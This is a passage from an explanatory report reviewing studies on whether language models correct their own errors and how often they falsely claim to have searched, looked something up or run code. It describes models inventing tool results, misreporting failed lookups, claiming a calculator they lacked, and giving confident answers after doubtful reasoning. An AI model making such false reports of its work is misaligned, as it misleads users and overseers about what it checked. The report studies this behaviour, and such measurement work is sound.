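Every model improved on SAT, and none turned a right answer into a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the problems. On sets of general reasoning and expert-knowledge questions, models did this on up to 13.25% of the problems. Only three of the ten changes in performance on Wordle and Hangman were statistically significant, and all three were gains. In Codenames, a game of one-word clues, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue on about 99% of turns and scored slightly worse.

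A second look also gives the model more computation, which can help even without checking. Huang and colleagues found that a majority vote over nine separate answers scored 88.2%, while a debate between copies of the same model, also using nine answers, scored 83.0%. Stav and colleagues did not compare their second look with a vote, so some of their gains may have come from trying again.

### Errors that models correct only in other people's text

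Whether a model corrects an error can depend on who appears to have made it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. In one example, a model corrected a user who wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, but when its own reply already contained that answer, it simply stopped. Tsui measures this blind spot as

1 − (accuracy after the model's error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

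The average blind spot for 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%. A model would have a blind spot of that size if it reached the right answer after 80% of users' errors but only 28.4% of its own.

Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could often correct the error but did not start to on their own. Tsui traces this to training data. The median example in several ordinary chat datasets contains no words such as "wait" or "hold on", while the median examples in two large sets of reasoning traces contain 30 and 170 of them. Training on 5,306 examples of corrected errors cut the blind spot by 76.0%. Reasoning models learn from a lot of such text, which may explain part of the improvement since 2023.

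Planted errors are probably easier to catch than natural ones. Tsui took mistakes that models had made and missed, and presented them as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

Noticing an error and fixing it are separate abilities. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors but corrected only 26.8%, while a Claude model detected 10.1% and corrected 29.1%. A fresh attempt can fix an error that the model never identified. A DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy corrected the smallest share of its errors, 16.7%, perhaps because the few it made were harder.

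### Locating the first answer in a reasoning trace

Reasoning models check their work without being asked. To measure the effect of this checking, researchers have to find where the model first reached an answer in its trace. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) split each trace into lines and had another language model mark every line that offered an answer. The marking model only had to recognise what would count as an answer, not solve the problem. Human reviewers examined 426 of the marked answers and judged 94% of them correctly identified.

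A program then compared each marked answer with the answer key. Kang and colleagues treat the text between one marked answer and the next as a reflection, and classify it by whether and how the answer changed. If a trace on Taylor's puzzle arrived at "India", went over the word again and kept it, that reflection would be confirming, although the answer is wrong. A change from "India" to "indri" would be correcting. The other possible changes are from right to wrong and from one wrong answer to another.

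The researchers applied this method to eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems, with 3,427 traces per model. More than 90% of reflections were confirming, and in most cases fewer than 2% were correcting. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

Even good checks can have a low correction rate, because a check cannot correct an answer that is already right. In another experiment by Kang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B solved 80.9% of the problems when it was stopped at the first answer a detector found, and 84.7% when it ran to the end. Continuing past the first answer therefore helped, but it reduced the error rate by only about a fifth, from 19.1% to 15.3%.

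Training on traces with more reflections made models more accurate, but not better at correcting wrong answers. Models trained on traces with six successive answers beat models trained on traces with one by about 4 points, and nearly all of the gain came from better first answers. Adding more examples of successful correction to the training data made no difference. Regardless of how many were included, the answer after a wrong one was right only about 4% to 6% of the time. These results make it more plausible that better first guesses contributed to thinking mode's gains in Spelling Bee precision.

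### Checks on intermediate steps

Kang and colleagues looked only at what happens after a complete answer. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, used GPT-5 to label every step in whole traces from four models on four sets of maths problems. They distinguish a rethink, in which the model changes its approach, from a recheck, in which it tests a result it already has. Rechecks made up about 40% to 58% of Qwen3-8B's reflections, and about 85% to 95% of these rechecks confirmed the earlier result.

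Many of these checks were unnecessary. The researchers built a system that compared each new recheck with similar past ones and told the model to move on if those had rarely found an error. This cut token use by up to 20.3% without reducing accuracy. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) got a similar result with a simpler method in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*. They blocked the word "wait" whenever the model gave it a low probability, which shortened traces by 8.4% to 18.7% and left accuracy nearly unchanged.

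The best evidence in favour of written checks comes from Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*. They divided 1,260 traces from five models into about 248,000 steps and mapped how each step related to earlier ones. The tasks covered competition maths, science questions and arguments about public policy. Traces averaged 19.1 checks on a recent step and 6.1 checks on a whole solution.

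In some of these local checks, the model explicitly corrected an earlier step. The original steps were correct 64% of the time and their replacements 84% of the time. The replacements contributed to a correct final answer 20% of the time, compared with 5% for the original steps. Language models did most of the labelling and judged whether each step was correct, so the exact figures depend on their accuracy. If their judgments were right, many of the corrections replaced correct steps, but the corrections still removed more errors than they introduced.

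Correcting a step does not always change the final answer. Lee and colleagues found that 79.6% of the wrong steps in reasoning models' traces had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of reasoning, and only 14.4% of the wrong steps led to a wrong final answer.

### Early guesses and repeated counting

A model may also keep checking because its result conflicts with an early guess. To find that guess, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The First Impression Problem*, made reasoning models answer each question immediately, 64 times, and compared these quick answers with the answer each model reached after reasoning. In one test, the models had to count how many times a letter occurs in a word. With questions in Chinese, DeepSeek-R1 was right 99.2% of the time after reasoning, but its most common quick answer was right only 55.8% of the time.

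R1's quick answer to how many r's are in "strawberry" was two. In one trace, it spelled out the word correctly and counted three, then wrote "Wait" and began to doubt the result. Across the letter-counting questions, R1's traces were 32% longer in the half where its quick answers were furthest from its final one. The models took about as long to reach their first answer in both halves, so harder questions do not seem to explain the extra length.

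Two experiments on a smaller model, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, tested whether the early guess causes the extra checking. In one, the researchers deleted the question from the model's input as soon as it reached an answer. This shortened the subsequent reasoning by 31% to 54%, and accuracy on letter counting fell by less than one percentage point. In the other, they trained the model on false statements about particular letter counts, which should have given it wrong first guesses. Its traces on those questions grew from 356 to 455 tokens, and its accuracy was 83.4%, compared with 89.5% after training on false statements about other words. True statements about the test questions had the opposite effect.

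The early guess can therefore make the model keep checking a correct count and sometimes replace it with a wrong one. A long series of checks may reflect a conflict between the guess and the count rather than a careful search for errors.

### A second attempt at an open-ended task

In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write new items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of questions whose obvious answers are wrong. In the best-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Unlike maths problems and letter counts, the writing task had many acceptable answers, but each new item had to have a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and could not copy a published item.

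Each model wrote four items per session. The researchers identified the items that failed and had the model explain what went wrong, write advice for itself and try again. Over 64 sessions, the average pass rate rose from 23% to 44%.

This rise is weak evidence that the explanations helped. The models retried only failed items, so the pass rate could not fall, much as in the early studies that used an answer key. If every retry had the same 23% chance of success as a first attempt, the expected pass rate would be 0.23 + 0.77 × 0.23, or about 41%. Asking the models to replace the failed items, without giving advice, also worked about as well as two of the three kinds of written advice. By the paper's figures for each model, reasoning and non-reasoning models both gained about 22 percentage points.

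When a retry failed, it broke the same kind of rule as before 85.4% of the time. A few kinds of failure, such as copying, were very common, so some repetition would happen by chance. Weatherhead and colleagues estimated this chance rate at 74.7%, which means the models repeated their errors only somewhat more often than chance predicts. Other language models scored the items, and they agreed only moderately with human raters.

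In one session, OpenAI's o4-mini chose a well-known riddle about lily pads that double in area. In its reasoning, the model mentioned the ban on published test items but wrongly concluded that the riddle was not one. On the second attempt, it gave the same justification and chose the riddle again. Its written check addressed the right rule but relied on the same mistaken belief as its answer.

### When an imperfect check helps

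A check does not have to be very accurate to be useful. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, proved this for a simplified model that proposes a step, checks it, and tries again if the check rejects it. Let p be the chance that a proposal is right, a the chance that the check rejects a right proposal, and b the chance that it accepts a wrong one. With unlimited retries, the chance that the accepted proposal is right is

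p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b]

This is greater than p exactly when 1 − a is greater than b, so the check only has to accept right proposals more often than it accepts wrong ones.

Suppose a model proposes 1,000 words for a set of puzzles, and 300 are right. The table shows what four different checks would do.

| Right words rejected (a) | Wrong words accepted (b) | a + b | Right words accepted | Wrong words accepted | Share of accepted words that are right |
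|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| 2% | 90% | 0.92 | 294 | 630 | 32% |
| 20% | 30% | 0.50 | 240 | 210 | 53% |
| 50% | 60% | 1.10 | 150 | 420 | 26% |

The check in the top row approves every answer, so it makes no difference. A check with error rates of 2% and 90% approves nearly every answer but still helps a little. The shares are the same if the model abstains after a rejection instead of trying again, but it then answers fewer puzzles.

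The gains from checking compound over several steps. In an example from Yu and colleagues, 80% of proposed steps are right, and the check rejects 30% of right steps and accepts 20% of wrong ones. Checking raises the accuracy of each step from 80% to about 93%. For a five-step problem, the chance of getting every step right rises from 33% to 71%.

The proof assumes that each new attempt is as likely to succeed as the last. A model that keeps giving the same wrong word breaks this assumption, and the check must then meet a stricter condition. Retries also take time, so a check that often rejects right answers can do harm when the number of attempts is limited.

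Yu and colleagues tested checking in very small models, with 1 to 16 million parameters, that learned multiplication and Sudoku. Checking improved accuracy on hard problems for all but the smallest. When they then trained the models with rewards for correct final answers, the models rejected fewer right steps when checking multiplication but accepted more wrong ones. If larger models respond similarly to such training, this could be one reason their checks so often confirm the answer.

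### Why the results differ

Long and colleagues' figure of 85% to 95% covers all rechecks, while Lee and colleagues' improvement from 64% to 84% covers only cases where the model replaced a step. A trace in which nine checks in ten confirm the earlier work and the tenth makes a good correction would fit both findings.

Checks made before a model settles on its first answer can improve that answer, even if later checks rarely change it. A model that tries "taddit" in a Spelling Bee trace, rejects it and moves on to "iota" has made a useful correction. If "iota" is the first answer it settles on, Kang and colleagues' method may not count that correction, because it happened before that answer.

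The tasks also differ in how easily a model can test an answer. A model can check a SAT solution by working through the formula, but to check whether a riddle is original, it has to remember the published ones. Word puzzles combine both kinds of test, because the model can read the letters in the text but has to remember which words exist. This may be why a second look helped less consistently in Wordle and Hangman than in SAT, although the two games also require good strategy.

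None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026, which may check their work better.

### How much a written check supports an answer

A model's approval of its own answer is evidence that the answer is right only to the extent that the model approves right answers more often than wrong ones. If it approves 98% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, its approval is almost no evidence, and in the table above it raises the chance that a word is right from 30% to 32%.

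The wording of a check gives some indication of whether the checked step is correct. Lee and colleagues found that in maths and science traces, steps that the model went on to approve were correct 78.1% of the time, compared with 66.2% when it expressed uncertainty and 45.6% when it expressed doubt. Doubts in a trace are therefore worth taking seriously, but more than a fifth of the approved steps were wrong.

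The number of checks is a poorer guide to whether an answer is correct. Several checks that all rely on the same faulty memory are no better than one. Kang and colleagues and Long and colleagues both found more reflection on easier problems, where a model is more likely to be right anyway. In Dang's letter-counting results, long checking was associated with a wrong first guess.

The presence of a written check is therefore weak evidence that an answer is correct, and the content of the check matters much more. A reader can repeat a letter-by-letter comparison, but still needs a dictionary to confirm that the letters spell a word.

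## How often models report checks they did not run

A reader can see a check that a model writes out, even if it fails to correct the answer. But statements such as "I ran the code" or "I looked it up" refer to events outside the text, so a reader can't tell from the wording whether they are true. To count the false ones, researchers need an independent record of what the model did. Some give the model no tools, so any claim to have used one is false. Others log every tool call and compare the log with the answer.

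Published rates range from zero to about 65%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers counted, what they divided it by, and what their methods could not detect.

In April 2025, the research group Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 "frequently fabricates actions it took to fulfill user requests" and justifies the fabrications at length when a user challenges them (quoted in O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025, *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*). This early finding establishes that the behavior occurred but doesn't include a rate, and "frequently" could mean one answer in three or one in fifty.

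### Pretended searches on word puzzles

The measurement closest to word puzzles comes from Qin, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *FlagEval Findings Report*. They wrote 19 puzzles in the style of the NPR radio challenges that Wu and colleagues had turned into a benchmark. In a typical NPR puzzle, the solver must find a world capital whose letters can be rearranged to spell a much-advertised drug (Tripoli and Lipitor). Each model tried each puzzle four times, without web search or other tools.

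GPT-4.1 mini then read the reasoning traces and answered a fixed list of questions about each one. One question was whether the trace contained a claim to have retrieved something from a live web search, and another was whether it contained a claim to have used another outside tool, such as a program. Each rate is a share of all of a model's traces on the puzzles, about 80 for most models.

Such claims were uncommon. Seven of the 14 model configurations made no false claims of searching or using other tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate of pretended searches, 4.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest rate of other pretended tool use, 5.0%, but each rate represents only three or four traces. With samples this small, a measured rate of 4.1% is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 11%, and even a model with no such claims in 80 traces could make them up to about 4% of the time.

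In one of these traces, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed to have written a program to test candidate answers, but its reasoning ended with a wrong answer. Its reply gave the correct answer, which did not appear anywhere in the visible reasoning.

The same models behaved very differently on other questions. The table shows how often they claimed in their traces to have searched the web on four kinds of task.

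| Model | Word puzzles | College course problems | Obscure factual questions | Guessing where a photo was taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.1% | 0.0% | 40.4% | 64.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.5% | 0.0% | 17.3% | 47.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.3% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3-235B (July 2025 version) | 1.3% | 0.0% | 4.0% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.3% | 0.0% | 1.3% | not tested |
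| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The claims were most common on factual questions that a person would naturally search the web to answer, such as how many goals the footballer Jihai Sun scored in the Premier League. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all of these questions, 81.4% of them correctly, so many of its invented searches accompanied correct answers. For the questions that models got wrong, Qin and colleagues confirmed that most of the material the models claimed to have retrieved from the web was clearly fabricated.

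These figures leave out some of the models that people used most. GPT-5's reasoning was hidden, so the researchers could not check it for claims. They had only summaries of the Gemini models' reasoning, and these may have dropped or reworded some claims. The questions also covered only the reasoning, so a model that wrote "I verified this online" only in its final answer would not have counted. A model that claimed to have checked the letters would not have counted either, because that needs no tool.

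A far more common mismatch on the word puzzles was a final answer that expressed complete certainty after the reasoning had expressed doubt. GPT-4.1 mini flagged this in 34.7% of Claude Sonnet 4's traces, 46.6% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 93.7% of those from an earlier version of Qwen3-235B. The rate for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which was run only once, was 15.8%. R1 made a similar error when it confidently answered "penne" after a failed search. Such an answer need not claim any check, but it hides the outcome of the model's reasoning.

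### Answers that report results from tools that never ran

Models can also invent results when they have tools. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, gave 13 models simulated tools for weather, calendars, medical records and shopping. A run counted as fabricated if no tool had returned anything but the final answer stated a result or action that could only have come from a tool. Refusals, empty answers and statements of intent did not count. Each model's fabrication rate is the share of fabricated runs among all its runs on the test, which numbered 200 for most models and 50 for three.

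Fabrication rates ranged from 0.0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes 3 8B, a small open model. Gurram measured these rates while secretly altering one detail of each model's first tool call, such as the city in a weather request. The alteration could not affect runs in which the model made no call, and the seven models with comparable unaltered runs fabricated at broadly similar rates with and without it.

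The table shows results for some of the models. A simple program applied the rule above, and GPT-4.1 mini separately judged the runs that had no tool call.

| Model | Runs with a tool call | Fabricated, by the program | Fabricated, by the judge | Judge's count among runs without a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | no such runs |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.0% | 10.5% | 12.0% | 24 of 28 |
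| GPT-4.1 mini | 85.0% | 11.0% | 14.0% | 28 of 30 |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.0% | 14.5% | 14.5% | 29 of 120 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.0% | 38.5% | 65.5% | 131 of 190 |
| Hermes 3 8B | 37.0% | 42.5% | 48.5% | 97 of 126 |

By the judge's count, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini invented results at almost the same overall rate. GPT-4.1 mini usually called a tool, but it invented a result in nearly all of the 30 runs where it did not. GPT-4o mini did not call a tool in more than half of its runs, but it invented a result in only about a quarter of those.

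The program rarely flagged a run that the judge considered honest, but it missed about a third of the fabrications the judge found, so its rates are minimums. The judge could also be wrong, and no human had labelled the runs for fabrication. A third method, which compared answers with the tools' logged output on tasks that had a checkable answer, gave Gemini 2.0 Flash a fabrication rate of 51%. The remaining records for the open models, including Hermes, contain only the final answers and the number of steps, so their rates are based on less evidence.

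All three methods would miss some false claims. The rule covers only runs in which no tool returned anything, so if a model looked up one drug and then claimed to have looked up two, the program would not count the false claim.

### How the harness produces invented results

Most of these fabrications depended on a flaw in the harness. To use a tool, a model wrote a line requesting an action. When it had what it needed, it wrote a line marked as its final answer, which ended the run.

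The harness did not make the model stop after requesting an action, so a model could write the request and its final answer in one response. When the harness found both, it accepted the answer and ended the run without carrying out the action, so the answer stated whatever result the model had predicted.

The same thing could happen with a dictionary if a model working on Taylor's puzzle requested a lookup of "imagi" and, in the same output, gave a final answer stating that the dictionary lists it. The harness would deliver the answer and discard the request. Someone who read the whole output would see a lookup request followed by a result, and would need a log of executed calls to discover that the lookup never ran.

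Among the nine proprietary models, 469 runs had no tool call, and in 462 of those the model had written a request and a final answer together. The judge's counts for these models add up to 272 fabricated results in the 469 runs, or 58%. In the rest, the answer was a refusal, a placeholder or something else that did not claim a result.

Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs in this harness, but in 93.5% when it used its built-in format for tool calls. Gurram therefore treats the rates as properties of a model in a particular harness. The harness alone does not determine the outcome, since GPT-4o called a tool in all 50 of its runs in this harness and invented nothing.

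Simulated tools do not seem to cause the fabrication. In a smaller test, four OpenAI models each did 80 tasks with simulated tools and again with real ones, including a web search and a Python interpreter. The fabrication rate was 13.8% with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones. This test used a looser definition that counted any confident answer without a successful tool call as fabricated. Some tasks were general questions that a model might have answered correctly from memory, without claiming to have used a tool.

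Ordinary grading can miss invented results. On 306 of Gemini 2.0 Flash's unaltered runs, comparing the words in the answer with a description of the task gave a score of 63.4%. When Gurram checked the tool calls and the reported values, only 5.6% were correct. An invented weather report could pass the word comparison by naming the right city. Three annotators who saw only the task descriptions also accepted, by majority vote, eight answers that described plausible results although no tool had run.

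### When the tool runs but returns nothing usable

A model may also run a real lookup and misreport the result. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested this by forcing models to call a tool that was set up to fail. Each question required a value that only the tool could supply, such as the balance of a fictional bank account. The tool either returned an explicit error or reported success but returned data the model could not use.

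A response counted as dishonest if the model gave a value that the tool's output did not support, or if it declined to answer and blamed a policy or limitation that did not exist. The rates below are shares of all responses to failed lookups. In the main results, which cover 688 questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the overall rate of dishonest responses was 14.1% when the prompt told the model to base its answers on the tool's output, and 10.2% with a neutral prompt that lacked this instruction.

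The rate depended heavily on how the tool failed. Each percentage in the table is based on 86 responses.

| What the tool returned | Neutral prompt | Prompt to rely on the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Success, with the value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | 30.2% | 45.3% |
| Success, with a corrupted value | 16.3% | 23.3% |
| Success, with outdated or unavailable data | 7.0% | 18.6% |
| Success, without the field the question needed | 11.6% | 14.0% |
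| Success, with no data | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| Success, with the output cut off | 8.1% | 3.5% |
| A server error | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| A timeout | 1.2% | 0.0% |

When prompted to rely on the tool, the model was never dishonest after an explicit error. The often-quoted contrast between 0.0% and 45.3% compares the dishonesty rate after those errors with the rate after the worst of six silent failures. The average across all six was 18.8%, which is still much higher than 0.0%.

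The 45.3% includes both models that invent an answer, such as a sum of money, and models that repeat unusable content as the answer, such as giving an account balance as "[REDACTED]". Sethi and colleagues do not give separate rates for the two. The second error is fairly mild because a reader can see that something is wrong with a balance of "[REDACTED]", whereas nothing would warn them that a balance was invented.

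For a dictionary, the most relevant failure is a lookup that succeeds but returns no data. The model misreported that result in seven of 86 responses (8.1%). Even this comparison is loose. An account that exists must have a balance, so a model that interprets missing data as zero is making something up, but a model that interprets an empty dictionary result as "no such word" may be right.

The prompt also affected the rate. With the standard prompt of CrewAI, a framework for building agents, the rate was 24.7%, though in a somewhat different test. None of the nine frameworks that Sethi and colleagues examined includes instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails. When they required Gemini to state, before answering, whether the retrieval had succeeded, the rate fell from 14.1% to 0.9%.

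Most of these results come from one model, and a larger model from the same family, Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled the responses. A human check covered only 30 responses. It led the researchers to drop 336 questions that asked for something outside the tool's stated purpose, because Gemini had labelled honest refusals of such requests as dishonest. The three other models they tested also fabricated more when prompted to rely on the tool than when given the neutral prompt.

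Since every model had to make a call, this test cannot detect claims about lookups that never took place.

### Claims to have run a program

Models that do calculations sometimes claim to have run a program when they have only written text. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, searched for such claims in answers to 436 problems about the atmosphere. Models answered in prose in one version of the test, and in the other they wrote a program that the researchers' software ran afterwards. The models could not run code while they wrote, so any claim that a program had already produced a result was false in both versions.

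A word-matching search flagged 26 responses from eight model configurations. Two automated annotators then separated claims of a completed run from plans, hedged statements and hand calculations. Ten responses remained, and two experts confirmed all ten as fabricated. Eight came from two versions of ClimateGPT, a weak model specialised in climate questions, and two from Qwen-3.6-27B. Two of the fabrications appeared in identical form in separate runs.

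Ran and colleagues give no rate for false claims of checking and explain that their search could not be used to calculate one. If the search covered all three runs of every configuration in both versions, it included at least 21,000 responses, and the ten confirmed cases would be about 0.05% of them. That figure would be a minimum, because the search could find only claims in the expected wording and did not cover reasoning traces. Counting all 26 flagged responses would not give a better estimate, since 16 of them were honest.

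The search also does not establish that stronger models report their methods accurately. One problem, on how pollution spreads from a source, required a particular set of published coefficients. GPT-5.5 claimed to have used them but calculated with a different set. Ran and colleagues treat this as a milder kind of misreporting and do not include it in the ten. The model did the calculation but named the wrong source, much as a model might check a word in another dictionary and claim to have used Merriam-Webster.

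The researchers could see the mismatch because GPT-5.5's calculation was in its code. Earlier benchmarks graded only final answers. When Ran and colleagues re-examined one, they found solutions describing program runs that had apparently never happened. The benchmark had graded these solutions as ordinary calculation errors.

### Conversations with real users

Researchers choose the questions in controlled tests, and people may ask for checks in other ways. O'Brien and colleagues studied conversations from WildChat, a public collection of more than a million chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024. Users agreed to share their chats in exchange for free access.

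This chatbot's public configuration shows that it could not search the web, open links, run code or remember earlier conversations, so any claim it made to have opened a page or run a program must be false. Screenshots of commercial chatbots usually don't show whether such a claim is true.

O'Brien and colleagues used language models to screen 11,429 English conversations that contained Python code, then reviewed the candidates by hand. In 450 conversations, a user seemed to assume that the chatbot had an ability it lacked. The most common assumption, in 221 conversations, was that it could access the internet. In 85, users treated the chatbot as a calculator; in 84, they asked it to run code; and in 62, they asked for an image or something else it could not produce as text.

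The chatbot sometimes went along with the assumption. It told one user that it had reviewed a file on GitHub. When another asked it to test its code, it claimed to have "tested against another website to ensure functionality". A third user gave it eleven numbers and asked which of them added up to 389. The chatbot wrote a program and then a block of supposed output with two combinations. Both added up to 389, but one included a 6 and the other a 14, neither of which the user had given.

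The study counts explicit refusals, not these fabrications. A word-matching program found refusals in 138 of the 450 conversations, or 30.7%. The other 69.3% is not a rate of false claims, because it includes honest responses. The chatbot might have given the user a program to run, warned about its limits or attempted the sum without claiming to have used a tool. The program also missed refusals with unusual wording.

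The chatbot refused most often when the task would have been hardest to fake. It refused in 62.9% of the conversations about images and other non-text output, compared with 35.7% of those about running code and 25.3% of those about internet access. The way the researchers chose the conversations may explain part of this difference. They usually left out requests for images or calculations if the user seemed content with a program instead, which would have raised the refusal rate among the rest.

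The study also gives examples of users who noticed false claims, but doesn't report how often users did. One user asked about a linked article, got a summary on a different subject and replied with the article's real title. Another asked the chatbot to draw random numbers for a chess-like game and later questioned whether it had done so. The chatbot then described two of the numbers as "purely hypothetical examples". In other conversations, users didn't comment on the false claim, though they may have noticed it and given up.

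Requests that assumed the chatbot had web access came from 144 internet addresses, 26 of which sent them in more than one conversation. None of the 62 addresses that sent requests for images and other non-text output did so in more than one conversation. People may learn quickly that a chatbot cannot draw, because no picture appears, but keep sending links if it falsely claims to have read them. The evidence for this is weak because, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, people who get an obvious refusal may stop using the chatbot and so disappear from the data. An address may also stand for several people.

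WildChat's models are now old, and many current chatbots can search the web and run code. That makes some of the false claims in these conversations less likely, because the model can do what the user asks. The remaining ones are harder to detect, because a reader can no longer dismiss a claimed search as impossible.

### Why the rates cannot be combined

These results measure different events, so averaging them would not give a meaningful rate of false claims. Gurram's models reported results from lookups that never ran, whereas Sethi's model did the lookup and misreported the outcome. Ran and colleagues looked for statements about running a program, and Qin and colleagues looked for claims inside the reasoning.

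The studies also gave models different opportunities to make false claims. In Sethi's test, every lookup failed. If a tool silently returned unusable data in 2% of lookups in normal use, and a model misreported 18.8% of those, only about 0.4% of all lookups would lead to a false report. Rates can also vary widely within a single study. In the table of pretended searches, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate ranged from zero to 64.8% depending on the task, so an average over those tasks would mostly reflect how many questions of each kind the researchers included.

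The method also affects the measured fabrication rate. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the rate was 38.5%, 51% or 65.5% of runs, depending on how Gurram identified fabrications and which tasks the method could score.

The studies measure false claims of checking as a share of all responses or of all failed lookups. For someone who has just read "I looked this up", the most useful figure would be the share of such claims that are false.

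| Chatbot | Answers that claim a lookup | False claims | False claims as a share of all answers | False claims as a share of claimed lookups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | 2% | 50% |
| B | 400 | 20 | 2% | 5% |

Chatbots A and B falsely claim to have checked in the same share of their answers, but a claim from B is much more likely to be true than one from A. A test that takes away a model's tools cannot reveal this difference, because every claim of checking made in it is false. It measures how often a model claims checks it could not have run. A model that does well on it might still make false claims when it has tools, and a model that does badly might not.

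None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, and some of the highest rates come from models that were already outdated.

### No measured rate for dictionary claims

None of these studies measures how often models falsely claim to have consulted a dictionary while solving a word puzzle. Qin and colleagues come closest because they used word puzzles, but they had no separate category for dictionaries. They might have counted a claim to have opened an online dictionary as a web search or as use of another outside tool, but they probably would not have counted a claim to have checked "standard usage" as either.

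Their results don't show how often models would be likely to falsely claim to have checked a dictionary, either. The Gemini models, at least, rarely pretended to search on word puzzles but often did on obscure factual questions. A question such as Taylor's combines the two. Finding five letters that begin and end with "i" is a puzzle, but whether "imagi" or "indri" is in a dictionary is an obscure fact that a person would look up.

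## Whether a false report of checking is an error or a deception

Counts of false claims do not show why models make them. Suppose a chatbot claims to have looked up "imagi" and the log shows no lookup. The model may have repeated, out of habit, a phrase that often accompanies answers. It may have confabulated, as psychologists say of people, by giving a plausible account of how it produced the answer without having access to that process. Or it may have told a knowing falsehood, claiming a lookup while representing internally that none took place.

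### What each explanation predicts

If habit causes false reports of checking, a model's claims to have checked should depend on the wording of the request and the kind of answer, and hardly at all on whether it checked. The model would write "I checked" about as often without a lookup as after one.

If a model's false accounts of checking are confabulation, they should occur mainly when the model has no record of what it did. They should resemble what a person would say about the same task, and the model's accounts should become accurate when it can read such a record.

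If a false report of checking is a knowing falsehood, it should vary with the model's incentives. The model would admit to skipping the check when there is no penalty for admitting it, and claim to have checked when there is one. Its reasoning trace might include a reference to the skipped check. Researchers might also find an internal signal that distinguishes the false claim from an identical true one.

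The last explanation requires some definition of what a model believes. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, define a knowing falsehood as a statement that the model believes to be false, and leave aside whether it intends to deceive. They accept three kinds of evidence of belief:

- The conversation contains clear evidence of the truth, such as a tool result.
- The model states one thing under pressure and the opposite when researchers remove only the pressure.
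- The model's training required it to learn the fact.

They call a falsehood contextual if the transcript alone establishes it, and introspective if establishing it also requires knowledge of the model. A false claim about a logged lookup is contextual, while a false account of hidden computation could only be introspective. Such an account would be a knowing falsehood only if the model had some belief about that computation.

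### How Claude adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) contains the clearest example of a model misdescribing its own processing. The researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, using attribution graphs, which map how features affect one another and the output. Features are patterns of internal activity that often correspond to recognisable concepts. The researchers draw the graphs from a simplified copy of the model, so each graph is a hypothesis about the original. They can test it by suppressing a feature in the original and seeing what changes.

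When asked for 36 + 59, the model answered 95. The graph showed two routes running in parallel. One estimated the sum as near 92 by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60. The other used only the last digits, like a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, the two routes gave 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

The researchers then asked the model how it got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach this method, and it also gives 95, but the graph for this conversation showed the same two routes as before.

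Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two separate kinds of learning. Training rewarded whatever internal steps produced correct sums. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and nothing required its explanations to match the steps it used.

Confabulation and habit both fit this example, because the account is plausible and also conventional. A knowing falsehood is a poor fit, because the model would have to represent that it had not carried the 1, and there is no sign of such a representation.

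In the same study, on a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, the model claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have. The graph showed no real calculation, so the number was apparently a guess. In another version, the next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user suggested a final answer of 4. The model worked backwards from that answer and gave the cosine as 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's working changed to match it. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the model did the calculation and reached the right answer whatever the user suggested.

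Lindsey and colleagues call the calculator claim bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense, meaning indifference to the truth. However, their graph traces the source of the number, not of the sentence about the calculator, so it cannot show whether the model represented that it had no calculator. The method also gave a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they acknowledge that the graph may have missed some of the model's computation.

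### Limited access to internal states

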